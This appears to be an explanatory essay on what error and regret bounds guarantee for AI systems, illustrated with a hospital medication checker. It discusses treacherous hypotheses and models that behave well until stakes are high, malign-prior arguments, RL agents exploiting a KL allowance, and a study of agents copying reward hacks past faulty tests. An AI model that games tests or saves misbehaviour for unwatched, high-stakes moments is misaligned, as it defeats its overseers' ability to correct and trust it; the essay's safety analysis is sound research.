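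The doubling method also tolerates invalid examples if it reduces a language's weight instead of setting it to zero. With N languages and M invalid examples, a suitable version makes at most 2(M + log₂ N) mistakes, or 30 for 1,024 languages and five invalid examples. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open whether a generator can combine their bound with a deadline. If invalid examples never stop but become ever rarer, the bound no longer guarantees a finite number of mistakes. Mehrotra and colleagues have shown that a generator can still eventually stop making mistakes in that case, even though no useful limit on the number of mistakes is known.

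### Why a finite budget gives no date

A bound on total error does not limit when losses occur, because a loss adds the same amount to the total in round 5 as in round 5 billion. Guaranteeing a time by which errors stop requires an assumption about how soon informative inputs arrive.

Solomonoff's mixture assumes almost nothing of this kind. Chernov and colleagues write that its universality "precludes useful statements" about how good its predictions are in a particular round. For simple classes, such as independent draws from one source, the typical inaccuracy after n rounds is on the order of 1/√n. But the mixture includes, for every n, hypotheses under which the process changes in round n.

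Description length does not bound the time of the last error either. A program of K bits can print zeros for a very long time before it prints a one, and the longest possible delay grows faster with K than any computable function. The error made when the one appears is still within the bound of about K total errors.

Such delays also affect how confident a learner can become. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an agent that has never received a negative reward. Under a Solomonoff prior, its confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can approach certainty more slowly than any computable function. However long the agent has run, some much later round has a short description, such as round 10¹⁰⁰. A hypothesis that matches the truth except that negative rewards begin in that round loses no weight relative to the truth until then.

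The agent becomes confident about the near future sooner because the next few rounds test its predictions. In each round, the agent assigns some probability to a negative reward s rounds later. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if the true environment has prior weight w and never gives negative rewards, the expected sum of these probabilities over all rounds is at most s ln(1/w). If the true environment takes 100 bits to describe, the expected number of rounds in which the agent assigns a probability of 1% or more to a negative reward in the next round is at most about 6,900. For a reward 100 rounds ahead, the limit is about 690,000, and it grows without bound as the horizon grows. This too limits only a total, so the doubtful rounds may come at any time.

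### Safety only in the long run

Guarantees for agents that act in arbitrary environments are often weaker still. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that sometimes defers to a mentor. They prove that its expected reward eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's, but they don't bound how long this takes. They explain that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because an agent may discover a trap only by falling into it, and can then never recover. Ebtekar and Cohen later obtained a rate for a different agent by comparing it with its mentors instead of the best possible policy.

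In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argues that even a very well-designed agent would have a probability below 1 of staying safe for its whole lifetime. Suppose an agent correctly understands what counts as evidence about the goals that humanity would endorse on reflection. It can presumably learn almost any goals, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, and with positive probability they will flip exactly the bits needed to produce that sequence. Cohen thinks the agent would presumably still be safe in the long run, because the proportion of flipped bits settles at a low level that a competent learner should be able to handle.

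The argument rules out certainty of lifelong safety, but not a very high probability of it. If the false sequence requires 1,000 particular bits to flip, and each flips independently with a chance of one in a million, the probability that they all flip is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Cohen accepts the risk from cosmic rays, and uses the example to ask what designers should aim for beyond asymptotic safety. In one reply, a commenter proposes a PAC-type bound, under which the agent is probably close to optimal by a stated time, and expects such bounds to be available for restricted environments with finitely many states, but probably not for general ones. Another reply mentions delegative reinforcement learning, which has a regret bound if a trusted adviser avoids traps.

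Asymptotic safety is a weak assurance even without hardware faults from cosmic rays, because it permits any behaviour during any finite period. An agent that was dangerous for its first thousand years and safe afterwards would satisfy it. Hardware faults also affect the stronger guarantees, since a flipped bit could delete the right rule from the checker's list.

### What an operator may say on a given day

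| Guarantee | Main assumptions | What an operator may say today | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake bound | The right rule is in the class, and feedback is correct | "With 32 rules left, the checker will make at most five more errors." | Which orders will bring them |
| Regret bound | Feedback allows the learner to compare rules | "Over a million orders, we expect at most about 1,860 more errors than the best rule makes." | How many errors the best rule makes, and when the extra ones come |
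| Cumulative log loss | The truth has prior weight w | "Total loss will exceed the true hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits." | The value of w, and which rounds bring the loss |
| Eventual correctness | Depends on the learner; often only that the truth is on the list | "Errors will stop at some point." | Whether they have already stopped |
| Known time of last mistake, for generation from a finite list | The target is on the list, and all examples are valid | "After this many distinct examples, there will be no more errors." | How long it will take to collect the examples |
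| PAC sample size | Independent draws from one distribution, with the right rule in the class | "We are 99% confident that this rule errs on at most 1% of such orders." | Which orders it gets wrong, and how it performs if the mix changes |
| PAC limit on bad episodes | A finite problem with repeated episodes | "With 99% confidence, only a stated number of patients will ever lose more than five points." | When they come, and whether smaller losses ever stop |
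| Uniform-PAC | A finite problem with repeated episodes | "With 99% confidence, a stated limit holds for every size of loss." | When the losses come |
| Mistake-bounded generation | The target is on the list, and all examples are valid | "The generator will make at most ten mistakes in total." | When they come, and how many it has already made |

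## Errors that fall at the worst possible moment

A hospital that relies on a limit of ten errors has to plan for them without knowing when they will come. Christiano's case for planning around the worst timing has three steps:

1. The bound limits how many errors the learner makes.
2. Nothing we can prove about the learner limits which rounds they fall on.
3. An assurance that rests on the bound alone must therefore hold wherever the errors fall, including on the rounds where they do most damage.

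Adversarial timing is the assumption that errors fall at the worst possible moments. Suppose 100 of a million medication orders are critical, meaning that a wrong decision would kill the patient. If ten errors fall at random, the chance that any of them hits a critical order is about 0.1%, whereas under adversarial timing all ten hit critical orders.

The second step is the most open to question, because a further assumption about learners might rule out the worst timing of errors. Christiano doubts that anyone can justify such an assumption, and he has two practical reasons for taking the worst case seriously. First, a system that fails under adversarial timing often has an unnoticed design flaw, such as training data that omit something important. Second, the errors might in some cases come when they do the most harm.

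### A check that one error ruins

Christiano applies this test to one of his own proposals, a method for training an AI on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. His example is whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. There are 1,007, so it is odd. After the AI answers, the overseer asks the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the halves at random and repeats the procedure. After about 13 steps, one number is left, and the overseer checks by hand whether it is prime.

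If the AI never gives an answer that would fail a check, all its answers must be right. But suppose its only mistake is believing that 1 is prime. It will count 1,008 primes and answer "even". It will make the same error for every smaller range that includes 1, so its answers will be consistent. Only a hand check of the number 1 can expose the false belief, and each run has about a one in 8,000 chance of ending there. On average, the AI will give the wrong answer about 8,000 times before anyone corrects it.

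This doesn't violate a mistake bound of one. An output counts as an error only if it lowers the learner's reward, and the overseer rewarded nearly all of these wrong answers. The AI has one false belief, on a subject that random checks rarely cover, and no hostile aim. Christiano concludes that the overseer needs a way to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it. A proof that a system works under adversarial timing would show that its designers had solved this problem and any similar ones they had not thought of.

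### Paying for important errors with trivial successes

Christiano bases his warning that a learner can make up for important failures with trivial successes on a thought experiment in *Online guarantees and AI control*. He imagines a predictor whose total score at least matches that of any strategy a human could carry out, and which is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them.

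Suppose the hospital's predictor forecasts both the right decision on each order and whether the order's reference number is odd. A person can only guess whether the number is odd, and loses one bit each time. The predictor has learned how the numbers are generated and loses nothing, so after 10,000 orders it is 10,000 bits ahead. It loses ten bits each time it is almost certain of the wrong decision and gives the right one a probability of only 1/1,024. It could therefore do this on 1,000 orders and still match the person's total loss. If only 100 orders are critical, those 1,000 could include all of them.

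Christiano proposes fixing this by comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as every strategy humans could carry out while consulting it. One such strategy, which uses the predictor for the reference numbers and human judgement for the critical orders, would score much better than the predictor alone. A predictor with low regret against this larger class therefore could not fail on 1,000 orders in this way.

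He calls the approach unsatisfying and thinks the behaviour it excludes would be very unnatural anyway. The approach is also limited because regret against the larger class is still a total, so a regret of 100 bits would still allow ten confident errors on critical orders. The comparison helps only if somebody can tell which orders are critical, because otherwise no human strategy could treat them differently.

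### Hypotheses that fit until the moment that matters

Christiano gives two examples of errors that could literally come at the worst time, both of which he calls somewhat outlandish. In one, a Bayesian learner takes seriously the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation. Until the simulation stops or its makers change it, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as an ordinary one, so the relative weight of the two stays the same. A learner that expected the simulation to end within minutes might act very strangely.

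The hypothesis loses weight when the end it predicts does not come. If the ordinary hypothesis began with a weight of one in a thousand, a mixture that follows the prediction with more weight can be wrong at most nine times. Christiano concludes that a system able to survive a few strange episodes could wait for them to pass.

The other example concerns models that developers select for good performance. Christiano compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve puzzles by allowing one child for each puzzle solved. The humans would probably come to love puzzles, but they would care about other things too. If they found out about this, they might deliberately give a wrong answer that helped them escape. Similarly, a model may score well because it does what its developers want, or because it has some other goal and a high score keeps it in use. The second kind of model might behave well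 until the stakes were high enough to make misbehaving worthwhile.

Here too, Christiano argues that the total number of errors is limited if selection continues after release. Each time the model departs from the task, its score falls relative to a model that simply does the task, so selection eventually favors the second model. This works only if the search has found such a model, and it might not have if, for instance, it got stuck on a solution that no small change improves.

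Testing can help if errors come at random. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, suggests running the system in n synthetic environments, each for as long as it will run after release. This could reduce the chance of a failure after release to the order of 1/n. Evan Hubinger, who introduced the term "inner alignment" for the problem of models that acquire their own goals, objects that a model might fail only when given a cue that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor at the time. Kosoy replies that a model trained only on synthetic worlds, drawn from the same distribution as the real one, could not distinguish testing from use. Hubinger doubts that such training would produce a competitive system.

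### Whether short programs contain such hypotheses

Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable hypothesis, including those that fit the data until a chosen moment and then fail. How much harm these hypotheses can do depends on their weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that their weight may be large. A very short program can specify a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings probably evolve in some of these universes. If such beings wanted to influence someone who used Solomonoff's prior, they could simulate that person's observations and change what happens next at important moments.

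*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* turns this into a comparison of description lengths. The ordinary hypothesis must specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the learner's observations come from. The rival hypothesis must specify another universe and a particular simulation inside it. That may take fewer bits, because the simulators would simulate only places where somebody makes decisions, whereas the ordinary hypothesis must pick out the learner's sensors from everything else in the universe, including dust clouds and the insides of stars.

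The post's author once rejected the argument and now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have vast computing power, and contain inhabitants who care about influencing other universes. The rival hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference, though only slowly, because there are many such moments.

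In the comments, one reader notes that the bound on total loss still holds for a computable version of the mixture, restricted to programs of limited length and running time. Another replies that a program with goals of its own "can wait as long as it wants" before making a false prediction. Both are right. The second reader adds that a program might lie about what would happen if the learner took some action. If the lie keeps the learner from taking that action, the learner never tests the prediction, and the program loses no weight.

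### The price of preventing one chosen error

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes a way to intercept such errors. A learner that imitates a human mentor should query the mentor whenever plausible hypotheses disagree, so that a false prediction leads to a query instead of a harmful action. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano, Michael Cohen and Kosoy tried to work out how many queries this would take.

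Christiano's test case has N equally likely hypotheses about the mentor, one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different wrong hypothesis errs and the rest recommend the right action. One hypothesis therefore disagrees with all the others on every decision, and the learner cannot tell when that hypothesis is right. To be safe, it may have to query the mentor on nearly every decision.

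With 1,024 hypotheses, a mixture that followed the majority would make at most one error in this case, well within its logarithmic bound of ten. But that error would be the catastrophe, and preventing it could take 1,023 queries. In general, the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. That many queries would be infeasible if w is anywhere near 2^(−10¹⁴), Christiano's estimate for a model of a human.

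Cohen accepts the example but expects the number of queries to be logarithmic at first, because ordinary observations should eliminate many wrong hypotheses at once. If this phase ends, the remaining hypotheses should be "treacherous" ones, which can predict the mentor correctly and deviate only at a chosen moment. The number of queries would then depend on the ratio of their weight to the weight of the true hypothesis, and Cohen thinks a number proportional to this ratio would be acceptable.

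Kosoy sketches an algorithm with a cost of this form. It assumes that the mentor has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and always acts the same way in the same situation. The symbols are:

- δ: a known lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis.
- ε: a known upper limit on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses.
- p₀ and p₁: the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1.

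The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. In each round, it outputs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε or p₁ = 0. It outputs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε or p₀ = 0. Otherwise it queries the mentor. Malign hypotheses can shift the balance by at most ε, so when the learner acts without querying the mentor, the other hypotheses alone would have led to the same action. Kosoy assumes that following those hypotheses is safe.

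While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner queries only if the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This takes about log₂(1/ε) queries. After that, a total weight of about ε is left. Each surviving hypothesis has a weight of at least δ, so there are at most about ε/δ of them, and every query removes at least one. The total number of queries is therefore on the order of

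log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| ε | δ | ε/δ | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 101 |
| 2⁻⁹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1,024 | 1,114 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

Christiano agrees that this settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic mentors. For mentors who act partly at random, he expects an overhead on the order of (ε/δ)², because a malign hypothesis could then make small changes to many probabilities. According to an earlier comment in the thread, the safety assumption has a problem because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

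The main disagreement is about the size of ε/δ. Christiano thinks it could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to specify, he would not be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more than a treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Cohen's best guess is that the intended model is shorter. A treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so removing the second computation should leave a shorter program. Christiano answers that part of a computation can take more bits to write down than the whole. A short program might derive a detailed model of a human that would be much longer if written out directly.

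Cohen also points out that a single treacherous hypothesis takes only one query to stop, however much weight it has. A high ratio leads to many queries only if the weight is spread over many hypotheses. Christiano replies that if a treacherous hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, adding 100 bits to it in every possible way gives about 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses that are no longer than the truth. Cohen concedes this. But variants that differ only in meaningless bits would all deviate at the same moment, and one query would eliminate them all. The added bits would force 2¹⁰⁰ queries only if they made each variant deviate at a different moment.

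Cohen doubts that treacherous hypotheses would spread out their deviations like this. Doing so would exhaust the mentor, but no single hypothesis would benefit from deviating at any moment other than the most damaging one. Hubinger raises the opposite possibility, that they all match the truth until the learner no longer consults the true hypothesis, and then deviate together. Another commenter gives an example in which the learner consults only the top 10,000 of ten billion equally likely policies. The true policy has a one in a million chance of being among them, and if it is not, the 10,000 could all deviate together without triggering a query. A threshold low enough to keep all ten billion prevents this.

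Kosoy first argued that ε/δ could be very large only if we did live in a malign simulation, but later withdrew this claim. A simulation hypothesis also explains why the AI's observations come from a place worth attacking, so it needs fewer bits to specify them, even if it is false. Kosoy then suggested a different prior that would remove this advantage, but Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in it. Nobody in the discussion could measure ε/δ, so the number of queries could be anything from about a hundred to far more than any mentor could answer.

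### Spending an allowance all at once

Even a learner with no treacherous hypotheses can fail at the worst time if another system searches for its weak points. Developers commonly train a language model to predict human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning, penalizing it for moving too far from the original predictor. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty may not restrain a capable agent.

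The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for its action to the predictor's. If the agent always takes an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence is ten bits. A limit on the total over the agent's lifetime is thus an allowance for departing from the predictor.

If the predictor were a perfect copy of a trusted human, the limit would be strong, because any action the human never takes would carry an infinite penalty. But a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out everything the human would never do. If it assigns 1% probability to such an action, its log loss rises by only about 0.015 bits, which barely affects its error budget. An agent that copies the imitator uses none of its own allowance, yet takes that action 1% of the time.

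A reward-seeking agent can do much worse after an event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House. For every hypothesis about the human, the imitator also considers a variant that makes the same predictions until this event and then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. Specifying the switch takes Δ extra bits, which is the number needed to describe the event, the reward and the target, plus a constant. The variant therefore has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and data from before the event cannot change this ratio because both make the same predictions until then.

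When the event occurs, the imitator must give the new policy as a whole a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). Adopting the policy then uses at most Δ bits of the agent's allowance, however long the agent follows it. Before the event, the agent can imitate the human and save its allowance. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it does not depend on how safely the human behaved.

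More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has yet to occur becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for a powerful agent that could take control of its own reward.

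An experiment tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and a second model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, without further training, was also the predictor. Each conversation had 256 tokens, and the agent had a total allowance of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

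The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for more of them. The agents used most of their allowance in the first few responses. After that, staying silent used very little of it because the predictor gave continued silence a high probability. With 20 nats, the agent also had enough allowance to switch from double to single spacing, which left room for still more replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

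An agent allowed ten nats of divergence can always follow a pattern that the predictor produces in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are persistently silent even that often. When they doubled the length of the conversation without raising the allowance, empty responses became more frequent for agents allowed 20 nats and stayed about as frequent for those allowed 10. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance in a long conversation, because diverging once can change everything that follows.

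The experiment shows that an agent can easily push a predictor into a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow. It does not test the general claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, and the agents did not wait for an unprecedented event. The researchers also discarded one of the seven trained agents because it had not learned to get much reward.

In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compares the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to fail. The reader suggests measuring divergence on summaries of the text as well as on single tokens, since a strange conversation might look stranger in summary, but notes that this would need testing. Another reader objects that any constraint based on imitation stops being useful when people want an AI to do things they can't. Cohen and colleagues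 accept that such a constraint could limit superhuman performance.

### Hostile or haphazard errors

There is some evidence that current models err haphazardly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into bias (consistently pursuing a wrong goal) and variance (inconsistent behavior). Larger and more capable models were often more incoherent. If this continues, failures on difficult tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the execution of a plan.

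This finding makes it less likely that a model saves its errors for the worst moment, but it is weak evidence about rare events. A model that deviated only when the stakes were very high would not add to the errors measured on ordinary tasks. The finding also concerns existing models, while Christiano's examples mostly involve much more capable ones.

Haphazard errors may not be spread evenly either, because learners tend to err on unfamiliar inputs, and critical situations are often unfamiliar. Suppose that only 1,000 of the million medication orders are of a new kind, including 50 of the 100 critical ones. If all ten errors fall at random among the new orders, the chance that at least one hits a critical order is about 40%. That is far below the worst case, where a hit is certain, but 400 times as high as if the errors were spread at random over all the orders.

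The assumption of adversarial timing is probably too pessimistic for a learner whose inputs arrive without regard to its weaknesses. It is much more accurate when something selects inputs or actions by their results, as reinforcement learning did with Mixtral. This selection can happen without hostile intent. For example, hospital staff who rewrite a held order until the checker approves it are searching for the checker's errors, even if they only want to save time.

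## From a count of errors to an amount of harm

A learner limited to ten errors can still make more than ten bad decisions, because it may repeat a bad decision many times before that decision counts as an error. The number of repetitions depends on how often people check its decisions, how long a correction takes to reach it, and how many copies of it act in the meantime.

### When people check only some decisions

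Suppose the medication checker wrongly treats pregnancy as irrelevant, and pharmacists review a random 1% of its decisions. It will keep approving orders for pregnant patients until a pharmacist reviews one of them. By Christiano's calculation, each counted error then corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, only one of which is corrected. A limit of ten errors therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

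Reviewing 10% of decisions would cut the average to ten bad decisions per error, or 100 in total, but would take ten times as much of the pharmacists' time. Christiano considers this reduction the biggest reason to review a significant share of decisions, though he expects there are better ways to choose them than purely at random.

The ten-sign checker can err only on orders about which its remaining rules disagree. If pharmacists reviewed all of those orders and no others, the limit would again be ten bad decisions. This requires a learner that can detect when its hypotheses disagree, which is easy with a list of 1,024 rules and much harder with a neural network.

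A checker that no longer learns has no limit on its total errors. Reviews might alert the pharmacists to them, but the checker would keep making them until somebody replaced its rule.

### Delay and many copies

Suppose now that the pharmacists review every order, but each finding takes a day to reach the checker. Forty hospitals share this checker, which decides 1,000 orders a day. An adversary can send 1,000 orders in a row that show only the first sign. The checker gives them all the same wrong answer, and the first correction arrives after the last of them. The adversary then does the same with the second sign, and so on, until ten errors have become 10,000. A checker that varied its answers within each day could avoid half of these errors in the worst case, but no more.

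The standard result on delay is in Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*. Take a learner whose regret (its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule) is at most f(n) over n rounds when feedback is immediate. If every piece of feedback arrives τ rounds late, a modified learner has regret of at most

(τ + 1) · f(n / (τ + 1)).

For a delay of τ rounds, the modification runs τ + 1 separate learners in rotation. Joulani and colleagues credit it to Weinberger and Ordentlich. With a delay of two rounds, the first learner answers rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second answers rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third answers the rest. Each learner receives the feedback on its last answer before its next turn, so it works as if there were no delay, but it learns from only a third of the rounds. When delays vary, the method starts a new learner whenever all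 existing ones are waiting for feedback.

How much a delay raises the bound depends on how f grows. A mistake bound that doesn't grow with n is multiplied by the full τ + 1, as with the ten errors that became 10,000. A regret bound that grows like √n increases only by a factor of √(τ + 1). For a million orders and 1,024 rules, a delay of 999 orders raises the limit on regret from about 1,860 to about 58,900, or from 0.19% of orders to 5.9%.

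Delay increases regret much less when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that it then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, by an amount on the order of the largest number of findings outstanding at once. On a stable problem, a learner that is 1,000 orders behind only lacks the experience of those 1,000 orders. Their theorem for the adversarial case also assumes that delays do not depend on the learner's answers. This assumption may well fail in a hospital, where the ward soon complains about a needless hold but a harmful approval may not come to light for weeks.

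More recent bounds use the sum of all the delays, D, instead of the longest one. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) matches the best known rate, roughly √(T + D) over T rounds, for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill always leads towards the best setting. If all findings on a million orders arrive 999 orders late, this is about 32 times the rate without delay. If only 1% are that late and the rest are immediate, it is about 3.3 times. A hospital can therefore lower the bound considerably by reporting most findings quickly, even if a few always take long.

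Copies matter because the delay in these formulas is counted in decisions. If findings arrive a day late, a checker in one hospital with 25 orders a day makes 25 decisions before a finding arrives, while a checker shared by 40 such hospitals makes 1,000. Using separate checkers would not solve the problem, because each would have to learn everything on its own. Even with immediate feedback, 40 separate checkers could make 400 errors in total, compared with ten for a shared one.

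The effects of sparse review and delay also add up. If pharmacists review 1% of orders and each finding takes effect 999 orders later, one counted error can mean about 1,100 bad decisions. About 100 occur by the time a pharmacist reviews one, and 999 more occur before the finding takes effect. The limit of ten errors then allows about 11,000 bad decisions.

### The low-stakes setting

Whether 11,000 bad decisions are tolerable depends on what each one can do. Christiano later defined a class of "low-stakes" settings in which they would be tolerable. In these settings, people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Among other things, AI systems must be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people, because retraining would come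 too late if they could.

His formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the expected value of the whole outcome, if the system behaves as intended from then on.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions between an event and the first decision by a system that has trained on it.

The target is that the system should fall short of an aligned model, one that does what its operators want, by a total on the order of

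ρ · k · √T.

Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the whole outcome if the system gives output y in step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let yₜ be the system's actual output and aₜ the aligned model's. The loss from step t is Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), which is at most ρ.

Consider the course of events in which the system makes its actual decisions up to and including step t, and the aligned model takes over at step t + 1. Its expected value is Uₜ(yₜ). It is also Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁), because the aligned model's first decision is aₜ₊₁. The two expressions are therefore equal, and when the losses from all the steps are added together, nearly everything cancels:

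[U₁(a₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(a₂) − U₂(y₂)] + … + [U_T(a_T) − U_T(y_T)] = U₁(a₁) − U_T(y_T).

The right-hand side is the value of making aligned decisions throughout minus the value the system achieves. The total shortfall therefore equals the sum of the losses at each step, even when decisions affect one another, because the loss from a bad decision includes its consequences for later steps.

That sum has the form of a regret. If the losses are convex and the aligned model stays the same, gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the system's settings in the direction that reduces its loss) keeps the sum to the order of ρ√T when k is 1. Christiano thinks a longer latency changes little in the argument, and the target allows a factor of k for it. A factor of √k is enough for convex losses, since the result on delayed feedback gives a bound on the order of ρ√(kT).

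The table shows three cases with a latency of 1,000 decisions. All losses are fractions of the total value at stake, ignoring constant factors.

| Decisions (T) | Stakes of one decision (ρ) | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible (ρT) | Christiano's target (ρk√T) | Bound from the delay result (ρ√(kT)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | one billionth | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 1 million | one thousandth | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 |
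| 100 million | one billionth | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

In the first case, the system loses at most a thousandth of what is at stake. In the second, the target permits losses of up to 1,000 times what is at stake, so it does not limit the harm. Here ρk equals 1, so 1,000 bad decisions could destroy the whole value before the first retraining, and later learning would not help.

The first case is reassuring only because the stakes are low. A million decisions worth at most a billionth each can lose at most a thousandth in total, even if all of them are wrong. Christiano's target improves on this trivial limit only when T is greater than k², here a million decisions. With a hundred million decisions, the target is a tenth of the trivial limit. Learning therefore contributes little until a system has been in use for much longer than it takes to retrain.

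### Whether real systems fit the formula

The proof requires convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex, so training may settle on a poor solution that no small adjustment improves. Christiano accepts that one can usually prove little of interest about gradient descent on such networks, but he thinks something like the bound should still hold. Failing to find the best settings should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so he compares the system with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must already come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and the argument requires little more than that.

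A hospital deciding between a network and its pharmacists wants to know which will make fewer errors. It can't learn this by comparing the network with the best one that training can find, because the network could match that one and still do much worse than the pharmacists.

Christiano also appealed to experience. The experiments that he knew of were broadly consistent with networks having such a bound in practice, and he was prepared to revise his view if other experiments were not. The bound could fail if a network forgets what it has learned. Suppose that one order in every 1,000 is an order for which only pregnancy matters, and that the network forgets how to handle these orders before the next one arrives. It will then err on all of them, making 1,000 errors in a million orders and 100,000 in a hundred million. This total grows in proportion to T, so no bound proportional to √T can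 hold. The errors would be hard to notice in an average over all orders, because they occur on only 0.1% of them.

The industrial evidence from Bosch and Cursor does not settle whether this happens. It shows that models can benefit from further training, but a regret bound concerns the running total of losses compared with that of one fixed model. Cursor's trouble with invalid commands also shows that continued training can make a model worse.

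Harm can also build up in pieces too small to notice. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand what the systems were doing. If each of a million decisions destroys a millionth of the total value and reviewers approve them all, nothing will be left and nobody will have counted an error. Christiano replies that low stakes isolate this problem without solving it. With sudden disasters ruled out, researchers can concentrate on finding an objective that accounts for such harm.

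Even a good objective cannot supply the exact values of Uₜ, because the right decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. At 1,000 orders a day, waiting five years for those facts would mean a latency of about 1.8 million decisions. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what one can know at the time.

The stakes of a decision can also depend on the decisions around it. One wrong character may break a correct program, while a second does no further damage. ρ must cover the worst decision at any point, so a single critical step among a million trivial ones is enough to make the bound useless.

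Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into a low-stakes part and the prevention of catastrophes. He begins with the low-stakes part because he can define it precisely, and he does not claim that real settings are low-stakes. Low stakes are a property of the situation, so a developer cannot make the stakes low by assuming that the system is well behaved. But developers do influence the stakes, since letting the checker send orders straight to the ward raises ρ and installing it in more hospitals raises k.

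### Cheating that spreads between agents

One way to keep the stakes of each decision low is to divide a large task among many agents and let them check or outvote one another. This works well if their errors are independent, but fails if they err on the same decisions. If three agents each err 7% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong only about 1.4% of the time.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how far one kind of error spreads: reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade programs written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could be honest and fail,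 report the faulty test, or cheat and pass. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on one OpenAI model.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' programs. Of those who saw a cheat labeled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each independently have a 94% chance of cheating, a majority vote will pick the cheat about 99% of the time.

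Agents often cheated even after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating teammate had been penalized. This reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each program and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent in each case saw the cheat, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents still cheated. Poor detection therefore cannot explain the result.

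Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows agents how to cheat, because it contains a working program that passes a test no honest program can pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

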